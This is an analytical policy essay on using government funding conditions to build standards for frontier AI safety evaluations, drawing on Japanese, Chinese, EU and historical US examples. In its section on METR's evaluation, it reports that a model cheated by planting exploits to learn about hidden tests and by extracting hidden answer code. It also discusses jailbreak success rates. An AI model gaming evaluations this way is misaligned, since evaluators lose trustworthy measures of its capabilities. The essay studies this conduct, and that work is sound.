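# Government funding conditions and international standards for frontier AI safety evaluation

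## Safety evaluations, standards, and what can be standardised

Governments that pay for technology sometimes attach a funding condition, which requires the recipient to help write a technical standard, contribute a draft to one, or follow an existing one. Such conditions could also apply to the testing of frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers test their frontier models for danger, as do a few dozen outside organisations and some government institutes, and they mostly choose their own methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, evaluators said that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports must contain. Whether funding conditions could help fill that gap depends on what a safety evaluation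 is and how much of it a written standard can specify.

### The parts of an evaluation

A safety evaluation tests a model to judge risk. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Others look at how it tends to behave, such as whether it lies or cheats to finish a job. Still others attack its safeguards, the refusals and filters that should stop it from helping a criminal. The tester must always decide which version of the model to test, what software to put around it, how hard to try to get it to perform well, which tasks to set, how to score them, and what to record.

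METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, publishes a lot about how it makes these decisions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. The version matters because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero on a hacking test, even if it is able to write one.

A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a harness to carry out tasks on a computer. The harness passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results, stores notes and stops the run at a limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, picks a harness that suits it, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. This work is called elicitation, and it aims to bring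 out the model's best performance. With too little elicitation, the model scores below its real ability, which makes it seem safer than it is in a test for dangerous abilities. The whole process takes METR at least one to two weeks.

The main test runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. In January METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also rewrote or removed tasks that were confusing or that a model could easily game. The choice of subject can greatly change the results. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that results were 40 to 100 times lower on tasks where a model has to operate a computer by sight.

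A safeguard's score also depends on how many attempts the scoring rule counts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the testing company's results, reports the chance that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) succeeds within one attempt. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the figure is 5.7% for requests about chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, which they probably aren't, an attacker who made twenty would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. A score for twenty attempts would be equally valid but would make the safeguards look much weaker.

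The last step in an evaluation is reporting the results. Developers often publish them in a "system card" when they release a model, but NPR notes that the card may contain little about how they got those results. Business Standard points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing happens inside the companies, so outsiders may have little information beyond the card.

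### One model, three results

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. (It is not the time the model spends working.) To get it, METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, the chance that the model succeeds is

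p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. To pin h down, the tester needs reliable results on tasks long enough that the model often fails them.

GPT-5.6 Sol made those results unreliable by cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model tries to score better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same type of harness. Testers have to decide how to treat such runs.

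METR's standard practice is to mark an attempt as a failure if the model cheats, because it did not complete the task within the rules. Scoring this way puts the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. But the model might have been able to complete the task without cheating, in which case this scoring understates its ability, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

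If METR counts the same runs as successes, the estimate rises to more than 270 hours. Finding a hole in a test environment takes skill, but not necessarily the skill the task was meant to measure. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure means little.

Excluding the runs avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the informative long tasks. The estimate becomes 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

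The same model and the same transcripts therefore give three time horizons that differ by a factor of more than twenty. METR says that none of the three is a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of "Critical", the level that OpenAI's safety framework sets for AI that improves itself. It based that conclusion mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities, and gave the time horizon little weight.

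The harness used to run a test can also change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. It isn't a safety evaluation, but safety evaluations face the same problem. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports the model's scores in two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Its best score was 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

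Two months earlier, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders had made the case for OpenAI's own settings in the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They explained that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but it also has a point, since customers use the model with those settings on, and a test that handicaps a model is a poorer measure of what it can do in the world. ARC Prize replies that a neutral harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. OpenAI's settings seem right to me for measuring what a model can do in use, and the neutral harness for comparing models from different companies.

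Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. The comparison that spread in the press set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

### Standards and the bodies that write them

*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, defines standards as documents that specify requirements, guidelines or characteristics of a product, service, process or system. A standards body is an organisation with formal rules for agreeing on standards. ISO and IEC are international standards bodies, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are European ones. An industry consortium is a membership organisation, mostly of companies, that publishes specifications outside those bodies. The nearest example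 in this field is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

Less formal documents often come before formal standards. In October, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out how the institute hopes to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform such standards.

Outsiders usually want proof that an organisation follows a standard. Conformity assessment means checking, by test, inspection or audit, that something meets a standard. Certification is an independent body's written statement that it does. Accreditation is an authority's confirmation that the certifier or testing laboratory is competent to do the checking. For example, if a company wants a certificate for its management of AI, an auditor examines the company, and an accreditation body confirms that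 the auditor is competent.

### Six things a standard can fix

The most modest kind of evaluation standard defines shared terms. METR has a definition of cheating, and Gray Swan publishes a "reward hacking" score, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Readers can usefully compare the two organisations' rates only if both mean the same thing by cheating. ICC warns that standards organisations already use different terms and methods to define AI risk, robustness, security and safety, and that the practical consequences are unclear.

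A standard can also specify the test method, such as how many runs to do, which harness to use and how to treat runs in which the model cheated. METR's rule on cheating is a small example, though it binds only METR. NIST, the US measurement agency, has drafts on benchmark practice. Methods are easiest to write down for tasks whose answers a program can check, but testers are moving away from such tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one of them, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. A standard could specify how many experts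 should score each design, but getting different experts to score alike would be much harder.

A reporting format leaves testers free to choose their methods, provided they disclose them. The G7 countries have a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and companies can use a common OECD framework to report how they follow it. An equivalent for evaluations might require testers to report the model version, the harness, the time allowed and how they treated cheating. Disclosure can ease disputes over method. For example, ARC Prize and OpenAI did not have to agree on the right harness, because ARC Prize decided to publish labelled results from both harnesses.

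Standards for organisational process apply to the company rather than the model. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set up AI management practices, including the ability to evaluate and reduce risks, and independent auditors can check compliance. This is useful, but a developer could pass the audit without knowing whether its model's time horizon is 11 hours or 270 hours.

A separate standard, AEF-1, covers evaluator conduct. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted it. It sets "minimum operating conditions" and includes questions about access and conflicts of interest. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five days to evaluate Astra, and that SecureBio got four. SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure let readers see how short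 the evaluation was, though the standard did not get SecureBio more time. METR similarly warns in its report on Sol that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, although METR says that the company's review changed none of the report's conclusions. Developers also write rules in this area, and OpenAI has its own guidance for outside evaluators.

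The sixth thing is the pass or fail threshold, the result at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's "Critical" level is one such threshold, but OpenAI wrote it for its own use. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, criticises the lack of an agreed way to identify when an AI model becomes dangerous, and proposes that federal agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months. It bases the scale on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biological laboratories. The nuclear comparison somewhat overstates how measurable AI hazards are, because a nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure. No one has found a comparable quantity for a frontier model.

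Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum that grades a jailbreak from zero to three on four criteria, including how much capability it unlocks and how easily an attacker could deploy it, and combines the grades into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then. If companies adopt the framework, they will have a common way to rate jailbreaks, but they could still disagree about thresholds, such as whether a critical jailbreak should delay a release.

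Vocabulary, test methods and reporting formats are easier to agree on than thresholds, partly because a company can accept a definition of cheating, or fill in a longer form, without delaying its model's release. They also leave room for disagreement, since a report can include two scores but a release decision has to be yes or no. A threshold also needs those other standards to be in place first. Under a limit set at a time horizon of 40 hours, roughly a working week, Sol would pass if cheating counts as failure, and fail if METR discards the runs or counts them as successes. Better measurement would remove that problem, but governments may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, even when they have the same test results.

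Money can plausibly help with the early documents, because drafting definitions, attending meetings, and running the same test in several harnesses to see how far the results move all require salaries and computing time. Getting the documents used is a separate problem, because a standard is voluntary until a law or contract makes it binding, and a funding condition applies only to those who take the funds. The question is therefore whether public money with a standards duty attached can both produce such documents and get the developers of frontier models to use them.

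## How a standards condition on public funding works

A funding condition has four parts. A government pays a recipient, the recipient promises something in return, someone checks whether the recipient kept the promise, and the terms set out what happens if it didn't. Ministries tend to announce the first two parts. The other two are in the detailed rules, and they probably matter more for whether the recipient keeps the promise.

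### Whom the government pays

Japan's Green Innovation Fund is a good first case because its rules are public and cover all four parts. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set it up to pay for technology that cuts carbon emissions, and NEDO, a state agency for energy and industrial research, manages the money. METI's *Summary of the Basic Policies for Green Innovation Fund* puts the fund's size at about ¥2.76 trillion. Projects are normally at least ¥20 billion each and can receive support for up to ten years. METI's *Green Innovation Fund* page lists nineteen projects, from offshore wind power to next-generation ships.

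METI publishes the full terms in *グリーンイノベーション基金事業の基本方針* (2026), the fund's basic policy. Companies must receive more than half of the spending. Universities and subcontractors can join, but the management duties and refund rules bind only the companies that deal directly with NEDO. A condition of this kind can therefore fail to bind the most important organisation. If a government paid a university to test frontier models, and the university bought access from a developer, the developer would have made no commitment to the government.

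Japan also has a fund for "Beyond 5G" communications networks. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) sets its policy, and NICT, a state research institute, runs it. The fund has two parts, of ¥118.3 billion and ¥33.5 billion (NICT, *情報通信研究開発基金の基本的事項の公表*, 2025). MIC's operating policy for the fund, *革新的情報通信技術（Beyond 5G（6G））基金事業 基金運用方針* (2024), allows companies with a commercial strategy to get up to half the cost of their research. They can also apply for a separate grant for standards work that covers half of costs such as travel and specialists' salaries, up to about ¥100 million over two years.

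A government can attach a standards duty to research funding, or it can fund the standards work directly. Funding only the standards work costs far less, and an accountant can check the spending against receipts. But this separate grant only reaches companies that choose to apply and pay the other half of the cost.

Local governments in China pay by the standard. SESEC, a project co-financed by the European Commission that follows Chinese standards policy, collected the rates of 21 provinces and cities in *Translation of the National and Association Standard Subsidies for Various Provinces* (2025). Some of the schemes have since expired. These are a few of the amounts, in yuan per standard:

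| Place | Leading an international standard | Taking part in one | Leading a national standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanxi (one reform zone) | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fujian | up to 1,000,000 | up to 500,000 or 200,000 | up to 300,000 |
| Yunnan | up to 500,000 | up to 400,000 | up to 300,000 |
| Tianjin | 200,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Inner Mongolia | 150,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

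The Shanxi payment of 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million) is an outlier. Most places pay between 150,000 and 1 million yuan for leading an international standard, which might cover a small team's time but would add little to a large company's budget.

### What the recipient promises

A participation condition requires the recipient to take part in standards work, usually by sending staff to a committee. An output condition requires the recipient to deliver a document, such as a draft test method or a proposal to a standards body. An adoption condition requires the recipient to follow a finished standard in its own work.

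Suppose a government funds a frontier developer and wants a common rule for scoring test runs in which the model cheats. METR got three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored such runs. A participation condition requires the developer to send an engineer to the committee that writes the rule. An output condition requires it to give the committee a draft. An adoption condition requires it to score its own models by the finished rule and report the result, even when its previous method would have given a more flattering one.

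Of the commitments a funding condition can require, participating in standards work takes the least effort and is the easiest to fulfill poorly. The engineer a company sends might say nothing for two years, or might attend mainly to defend the company's own method. Contributing a draft takes more work and may reveal how the company tests its models. Only adopting the standard changes the tests themselves, and this can be expensive because the company may have to delay a release.

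Output conditions are difficult for funders who want results because the recipient doesn't control the committee, and a company can write an excellent draft and still lose the vote. Japanese and European funders mostly avoid conditions that depend on the committee's decision, while many Chinese schemes leave the risk with the company. SESEC's *Provincial Measures of Subsidy Funds across China for Standardization* (2023) includes a notice from Hubei that offered subsidies for national standards only after their official release, so a company whose draft failed would get nothing under it.

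If no standard exists when the parties sign the grant, an adoption condition requires the recipient to promise to follow a document that nobody has written yet. A cautious lawyer would advise against that promise or want a way to withdraw from it. There is little to adopt for frontier evaluations, so a government would have to start with participation and output conditions, or name a specific draft and accept that it may be out of date by the time the money arrives.

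### Duties and encouragement

Much official language about standards and funding creates no duty for anyone. For example, the Japanese government's *New International Standards Strategy* (Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, June 2025) is mild in its main text on research funding: ministries "should be urged to incorporate standardization at an early stage" in the programmes they fund, and the government will monitor their progress.

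The appendix is firmer, and includes a measure to "require private sector entities to clearly present" an international standards strategy, among other business plans, with a commitment from management to achieve it. The appendix lists seven research programmes as precedents, including the Green Innovation Fund and the Beyond 5G fund. This is a real condition, but it requires companies to produce their own plans rather than drafts that a standards committee can use.

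Even that much is hard to find in the Green Innovation Fund's own rules. The basic policy explains that companies need to consider standards early if they want to expand quickly, and it offers help by allowing the fund to support standards work during research and demonstration. Applicants must also submit a long-term business strategy, and any standards plan presumably goes there, under management's general commitment to the whole project. If so, a company that quietly dropped its standards work would be at risk only if reviewers treated this as a sign of weak commitment.

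Japan's measures on procurement and subsidies come closest to adoption conditions. The Industrial Standardization Act already obliges public bodies to act "with due regard" to Japanese national standards when they specify the industrial products they buy. The 2025 strategy adds a survey of how ministries use standards in purchasing and subsidies, to be followed by efforts to promote their use. If a ministry refuses to buy products that don't meet a standard, suppliers have a strong reason to meet it. The "due regard" requirement is weaker because a ministry can consider a standard and still buy a product that doesn't meet it.

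The strategy also makes AI one of its strategic domains, the fields where Japan wants to step up its standards work immediately. It lists AI safety as a potential target, promises to promote international standards on AI safety requirements, and assigns the field to the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, MIC and METI. The strategy doesn't specify a test method or put any duty on companies that train AI models, so for now it only states where officials intend to put their effort.

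China's best-known figure on research and standards is also a target for officials. Under the 2021 national standardisation outline, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the "proportion of standardization research content" in programmes on general-purpose key technologies and applied science was to exceed 50% by 2025. The Chinese wording can also be read as the share of such projects that yield research results for standards. Neither reading requires half of the projects to produce a published standard, though people sometimes describe the target that way. A ministry could meet it by writing output conditions into its grants or by picking projects that were going to do standards work anyway.

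The European Union's rules distinguish duties from advice more clearly. The model grant agreement for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires recipients to use their best efforts to exploit their results for up to four years after a project ends. They can do this by contributing to a standard or in other ways. If their results are included in a standard, they must normally ask the standards body to acknowledge the EU funding. If the call for proposals requires it, they must also tell the funder if their results could reasonably be expected to contribute to European or international standards.

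These duties are binding, but none of them requires anyone to attend a standards committee or draft a standard. An individual project's grant agreement can require more. The agreement includes the project's description of work, so a consortium that promises there to submit a draft test method to a standards body must do so. For a funder who wants an evaluation standard, this is the most practical clause in the European design, because it requires only one line in a call for proposals and no new law.

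The European Commission's *Code of Practice on standardisation in the European Research Area* (2023) encourages research projects to consider standards from the start, and universities to train their staff for standards work and give them credit for it. This is sensible advice, because researchers who build careers on papers have little reason to spend a week negotiating definitions. But the Commission issued the code as a recommendation, which has no binding force in EU law, and a university that ignores it loses no money.

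### Who checks, and what they count

Under the Green Innovation Fund, a working group of outside experts in technology, business and finance checks on the companies. The chief executives of the main companies explain their progress to the group every year. Every participating company also files an annual form on how its management supports the project, including whether the project affects executives' pay, whether the board has passed a resolution on it, and how many people and how much money the company has assigned.

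Nearly all of this measures effort, as METI intended. Under the policy, METI cannot demand a refund solely because a company missed its research goals, since ambitious projects sometimes fail. The same reasoning suits standards work, where a committee can reject a good proposal. The drawback is that a company can display effort more easily than it can produce results. An executive who gives a polished presentation once a year may look committed to people who have never seen the draft.

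The Beyond 5G fund has similar annual hearings, and NICT also reviews each project at set points called stage gates. When a company gets the separate grant for standards work, both the hearings and the stage gates cover that work. This is better than leaving it inside a general business plan, because reviewers have to ask what the company did at standards meetings.

Governments also choose indicators to judge their own programmes. The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters gives "securing key positions and the number of international standards proposals" as examples of indicators for its chosen domains. The indicator for one transport research institute is the number of meetings attended. For research funding, the Cabinet Office counts the funding programmes that require standards work.

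Officials can collect such figures within a year, while a standard may take several years to finish and longer to spread. The figures are therefore reasonable early indicators but poor final ones, because Japan could chair a committee on AI testing and submit ten proposals while every developer continued to use its own test harness. The strategy includes plans to examine whether standards work solves problems, creates markets and helps the economy. Its appendix also lists an analysis of how well government support works when standards activity is one of the requirements, but gives no indicators for it.

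Payment per standard encourages quantity more directly. If a province pays the same for a thin standard as for a thorough one, a company can earn more by splitting one document into two. Local governments seem aware of the problem. Sichuan caps what an organization can receive for national and sector standards at 800,000 yuan a year. Beijing pays no more than the actual expenses of writing and promoting a standard, which removes the profit from padding. The 2021 outline also called for a shift from quantity to quality.

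### What happens when the recipient fails

The Green Innovation Fund penalises companies in steps. If the working group decides that a company's management or organisation falls short, for example because the chief executive refuses to attend, it tells the company what to improve. For subsidised projects, NEDO then stops paying until the company improves. If the company still hasn't responded adequately in the following financial year, the working group recommends ending the project and a higher committee makes the final decision. If the committee ends the project, NEDO pays nothing for that year and claims back part of what it paid earlier.

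The refund is the money the company received in the year of the warning, multiplied by a rate that the working group picks from three levels. METI gives 10%, 30% and 50% as examples. METI also holds back part of the money as a bonus, which NEDO can pay at the end of a project. The bonus is the project's total cost, multiplied by a rate such as 10% and by the degree to which the company met its targets.

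Suppose a project costs ¥20 billion over ten years, all of it public money, with 10% reserved for the bonus. NEDO pays out ¥1.8 billion a year, so a refund at the 50% rate would be ¥0.9 billion, or 4.5% of the total. The bonus for meeting every target would be ¥2 billion. If a company failed badly enough for NEDO to end its project, it would also lose its remaining instalments, which is a serious threat in year three but a minor one in year nine.

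The warning also lets a company neglect its duties until the working group complains, then fix the problem within a year and refund nothing. This is humane and probably wise for research, but it might be too slow for a standards committee, which could settle the main questions before the grace period ends.

Funders may also be reluctant to impose large penalties. If NEDO ended a ¥20 billion hydrogen project because the company had stopped going to standards meetings, it would lose the project it mainly wanted in order to punish the loss of standards work it valued less. Companies can foresee this, so they may not take the threat seriously. NEDO could more easily withhold a smaller payment that depends only on the standards work.

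The other designs rely more on withholding money than on recovering it. The Beyond 5G fund's first award covers only one or two years of a plan that can last five, and NICT sets the amounts for later years after the stage-gate review. The fund's operating policy has no refund formula. Hunan pays for its major standards projects in annual instalments and releases the last one only after accepting and evaluating the work. Under Horizon Europe, the funder can reduce the grant of a recipient that breaches its duties, roughly in proportion to how serious the breach is.

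### When a firm accepts, and when it complies

Two inequalities capture most of what these designs are trying to do. Let F be the grant, and assume for simplicity that the firm would have done the funded research anyway, so the grant is worth its full amount. Let c be the net cost of keeping the standards promise. It includes salaries, travel, the know-how the firm gives away and any delay to its products, minus whatever the firm gains from having the standard. A firm that intends to keep its promise accepts the grant if

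F > c

If c is negative, the firm gains from the standard and would do the work unpaid, so the condition doesn't change what the firm does. This may be common, since the firms most eager to write a standard are often those whose own method it would adopt.

Once the firm has the money, F no longer helps the funder, because the firm holds it either way. Let p be the chance that the funder notices a breach and recovers the grant, and let V be the value of the future grants that a firm loses by breaking its word. A firm that complies ends up with F − c + V. A firm that breaks the promise keeps F and expects to repay pF, so it ends up with F − pF. Complying is better when

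c < pF + V

If the funder can recover only a fraction r of the grant, pF shrinks to prF. In the Green Innovation Fund example, r was at most 4.5%.

Suppose a developer is offered ¥100 million if it promises to draft a test method and see it through the committee, which would cost it ¥30 million. If it breaks the promise, it faces a 20% chance of clawback and loses future grants worth ¥5 million. The developer accepts because ¥100 million is more than ¥30 million. Once it has the money, it drops the work because the ¥30 million cost is more than the expected penalty of ¥25 million (0.2 × ¥100 million + ¥5 million). Complying would leave it with ¥75 million, including the future grants, while breaking the promise leaves it with ¥80 million on average.

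The grant also attracts firms that never meant to comply. Suppose drafting the method would cost another developer ¥150 million. Under the first inequality, it should refuse the grant, but it can take the money, do nothing and still expect to keep ¥80 million. A company's signature is therefore weak evidence that it will comply.

Raising the grant by ¥10 million adds only ¥2 million to the right-hand side of the second inequality, so the funder would have to pay more than ¥125 million to get ¥30 million of work. Raising p is cheaper if the funder can do it, but that requires staff who understand the draft and a ministry willing to demand money back from a company it chose.

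Staged payment is usually the better fix. Let the funder hold back an amount H until the developer delivers, and assume that it never pays H to a developer that doesn't. The second inequality becomes

c < p(F − H) + H + V

If the funder pays ¥60 million at the start and holds back ¥40 million, the right-hand side is 12 + 40 + 5, or 57, which is well above 30. The developer therefore does the work. It still ends up with ¥75 million, compared with the ¥48 million it would now have if it broke the promise. Holding back anything more than ¥6.25 million would be enough. Withheld money has more effect than money already paid because the developer is certain to lose it by breaking the promise, whereas the funder has only a 20% chance of recovering what it has paid.

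The trigger for the final payment also matters. If the funder pays when the developer submits a sound draft, the developer controls whether it gets paid. If the funder pays only when the committee approves the draft, and good drafts win approval half the time, the ¥40 million has an expected value of ¥20 million. The advantage of complying then falls from ¥27 million to ¥7 million, which a slightly more expensive draft or a slightly more hostile committee would eliminate.

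If the funder holds money back, a start-up may not be able to pay its engineers while it waits, which is one reason funders give advances. The developer with costs of ¥150 million also still gains by taking the first ¥60 million and then quitting. To keep such firms out, the funder would have to make the first payment small or pay almost entirely on delivery, as the Chinese schemes do.

Adoption conditions are harder, because the duty often continues after the last payment. For example, following the new test standard might cost the developer ¥10 million a year for three years. The Green Innovation Fund's bonus rule could help. In subsidised projects, a company has to return its bonus if it misses the goals of its commercial plan during the three years after the project. It returns the whole bonus for a miss in the first year, two-thirds in the second and one-third in the third. METI's examples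 of such goals are sales, continued investment, use of patents and money raised, but a funder could also make testing every new model by the standard a goal.

In the example, a repayable bonus of ¥30 million, with reliable checks, keeps the developer following the standard for three years. If it stops in the first year, it saves ¥30 million in costs but loses the bonus and its future grants, together worth ¥35 million. Stopping in the second year saves ¥20 million and loses ¥25 million, and stopping in the third saves ¥10 million and loses ¥15 million. The repayment falls with the remaining cost, so the developer would lose more than it saved by stopping in any of these years. In the fourth year it has no bonus left to repay, and following the standard still costs ¥10 million a year while future grants are worth only ¥5 million, so it goes back to its own tests.

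## What standards conditions achieved in other technologies

Most projects in Japan's two funds are still running, so evidence on whether standards conditions work has to come from older programmes. The longest records are American, and two of them concern how to get computers from different manufacturers to exchange data.

### The TCP/IP requirement in NSFNET

In the mid-1980s, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) wanted to give more scientists access to supercomputers. The 1986 article *Computer networking for scientists* describes how NSF bought time on existing machines, including those at Purdue University and Boeing, and started a network, NSFNET, to connect researchers to the supercomputers and to each other. NSFNET needed a protocol, a set of rules that computers follow when they exchange data.

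NSF hired Dennis Jennings in 1985 to lead the NSFNET project. According to Living Internet, a history website, he decided that the network would be open to research in general, serve as the backbone for a set of regional networks, and run on TCP/IP, the protocols of the Defense Department's ARPANET. The choice of TCP/IP worked as an adoption condition. NSF paid for the backbone and let regional networks use it for free, but a campus had to use TCP/IP to exchange data across it.

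NSF hardly needed to check compliance, since a campus that ignored the rule could not get data through, so it could supervise the project lightly. Hans-Werner Braun, who worked on the backbone, recalled in Living Internet's account that he would phone NSF's Steve Wolff, get his approval, and go ahead "without any paperwork or additional funding".

The first NSFNet backbone connected six supercomputer centres at 56 kilobits per second, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *NSF funds establishment of NSFNet to connect its supercomputing centers* (1986). NSF then paid a partnership of IBM, the phone company MCI, the State of Michigan and a research network called Merit to make it about 28 times faster. According to the Computer History Museum's *Internet History of 1980s*, the whole internet had 2,000 computers at the end of 1985, and the backbone led to several new regional networks.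 The backbone connected 217 networks in July 1988 and more than 50,000 by April 1995, when NSF retired it.

NSF did not cause all of that growth. TCP/IP already worked, and CSNET, an earlier network for computer scientists, was growing quickly before NSFNET existed. No good comparison group exists, so nobody can say how fast TCP/IP would have spread among universities without NSF's money. Most likely, NSF gave every campus a strong reason to use a protocol that already had a head start. Choosing TCP/IP was riskier than it looks now, because much of the federal government was preparing to adopt a rival.

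### The GOSIP purchasing mandate

The rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols from ISO. It appealed to governments because it was a formal international standard that no single company owned. In September 1986, the agency that later became NIST brought together 19 government organisations to choose which OSI protocols the government should buy, according to History of Computer Communications. They produced the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP).

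According to *GOSIP Overview*, the government adopted GOSIP in February 1989 and enforced it from August 1990. Agencies had to specify it whenever they bought new network products or made major upgrades. This was a condition on purchasing and involved no grants. The aims in NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) include cutting costs by widening the choice of suppliers and encouraging companies to develop OSI products, so the government hoped its orders would create a market for them.

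The rule was less strict than it sounds. An agency's head could grant a waiver if compliance would harm the agency's mission or cost too much. Agencies could also buy non-OSI network products alongside OSI ones "for the indefinite future". The first version covered only email and file transfer. Protocols for using a remote computer became mandatory in October 1992, more than two years after enforcement began.

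An agency could therefore satisfy the rule by buying OSI software and then keep using TCP/IP. In 1994 Tech Monitor reported observers' claims that agencies had never unwrapped most of the OSI technology they bought under the mandate. The observers were unnamed, so their claims are weak evidence that the proportion was so high. Medin (1994), in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, told colleagues that NIST planned to extend the rule from acquisition to "acquisition and use", but make it a recommendation instead of a requirement.

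Milo Medin, who worked at NASA, and Wolff of NSF had both sat on the federal panel behind those changes. When NIST announced the panel, it noted that companies sold fewer products for OSI than for the internet protocols. The panel concluded in May 1994 that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. It advised agencies to consider technical merit and the market as well as a protocol's status as a standard. According to NASA slides, the panel's draft drew 81 comments. American organisations supported it by two to one, while foreign ones opposed it by three to one, perhaps because some of their governments had made similar commitments to OSI.

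The mandate ended in May 1995 with NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2*. The new text recommends open, voluntary standards and gives those of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TCP/IP, the same status as ISO's.

GOSIP failed partly because NSFNET succeeded, so the two cases aren't independent evidence. One part of the government was telling agencies to buy OSI software while another was paying for a fast national network that ran on TCP/IP. A stricter mandate might have persuaded agencies to use the OSI software they had bought, but they would have had few people to exchange data with.

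### Payments for electronic health records

Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the US government paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records. To qualify, they had to have software certified against federal criteria and show that they were using it in specified ways, which the programme called "meaningful use".

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha's study had a comparison group, which the network cases lack. The law offered the payments to general acute-care hospitals but not to some other kinds, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. According to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, the study followed 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, and acute-care hospitals received $21 billion.

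Before the payments began, the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards it rose by 14.2 points a year. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points, as the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports. The estimated effect is the first change minus the second:

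(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8

This agrees with the 8 points a year in AJMC's *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals*. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that sped up adoption equally in all hospitals, such as better software. Someone who looked only at the eligible hospitals would have credited the Act with 11 points.

The method assumes that without the Act, adoption would have sped up by the same amount in both groups. This is debatable because new technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly. The eligible hospitals were further along in 2010, so they might have sped up more anyway, in which case the estimate of 7.8 is too high. But if the payments also led software companies to make better products, which ineligible hospitals then bought, the estimate is too low. Even so, it is large, and no other standards condition has evidence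 this good.

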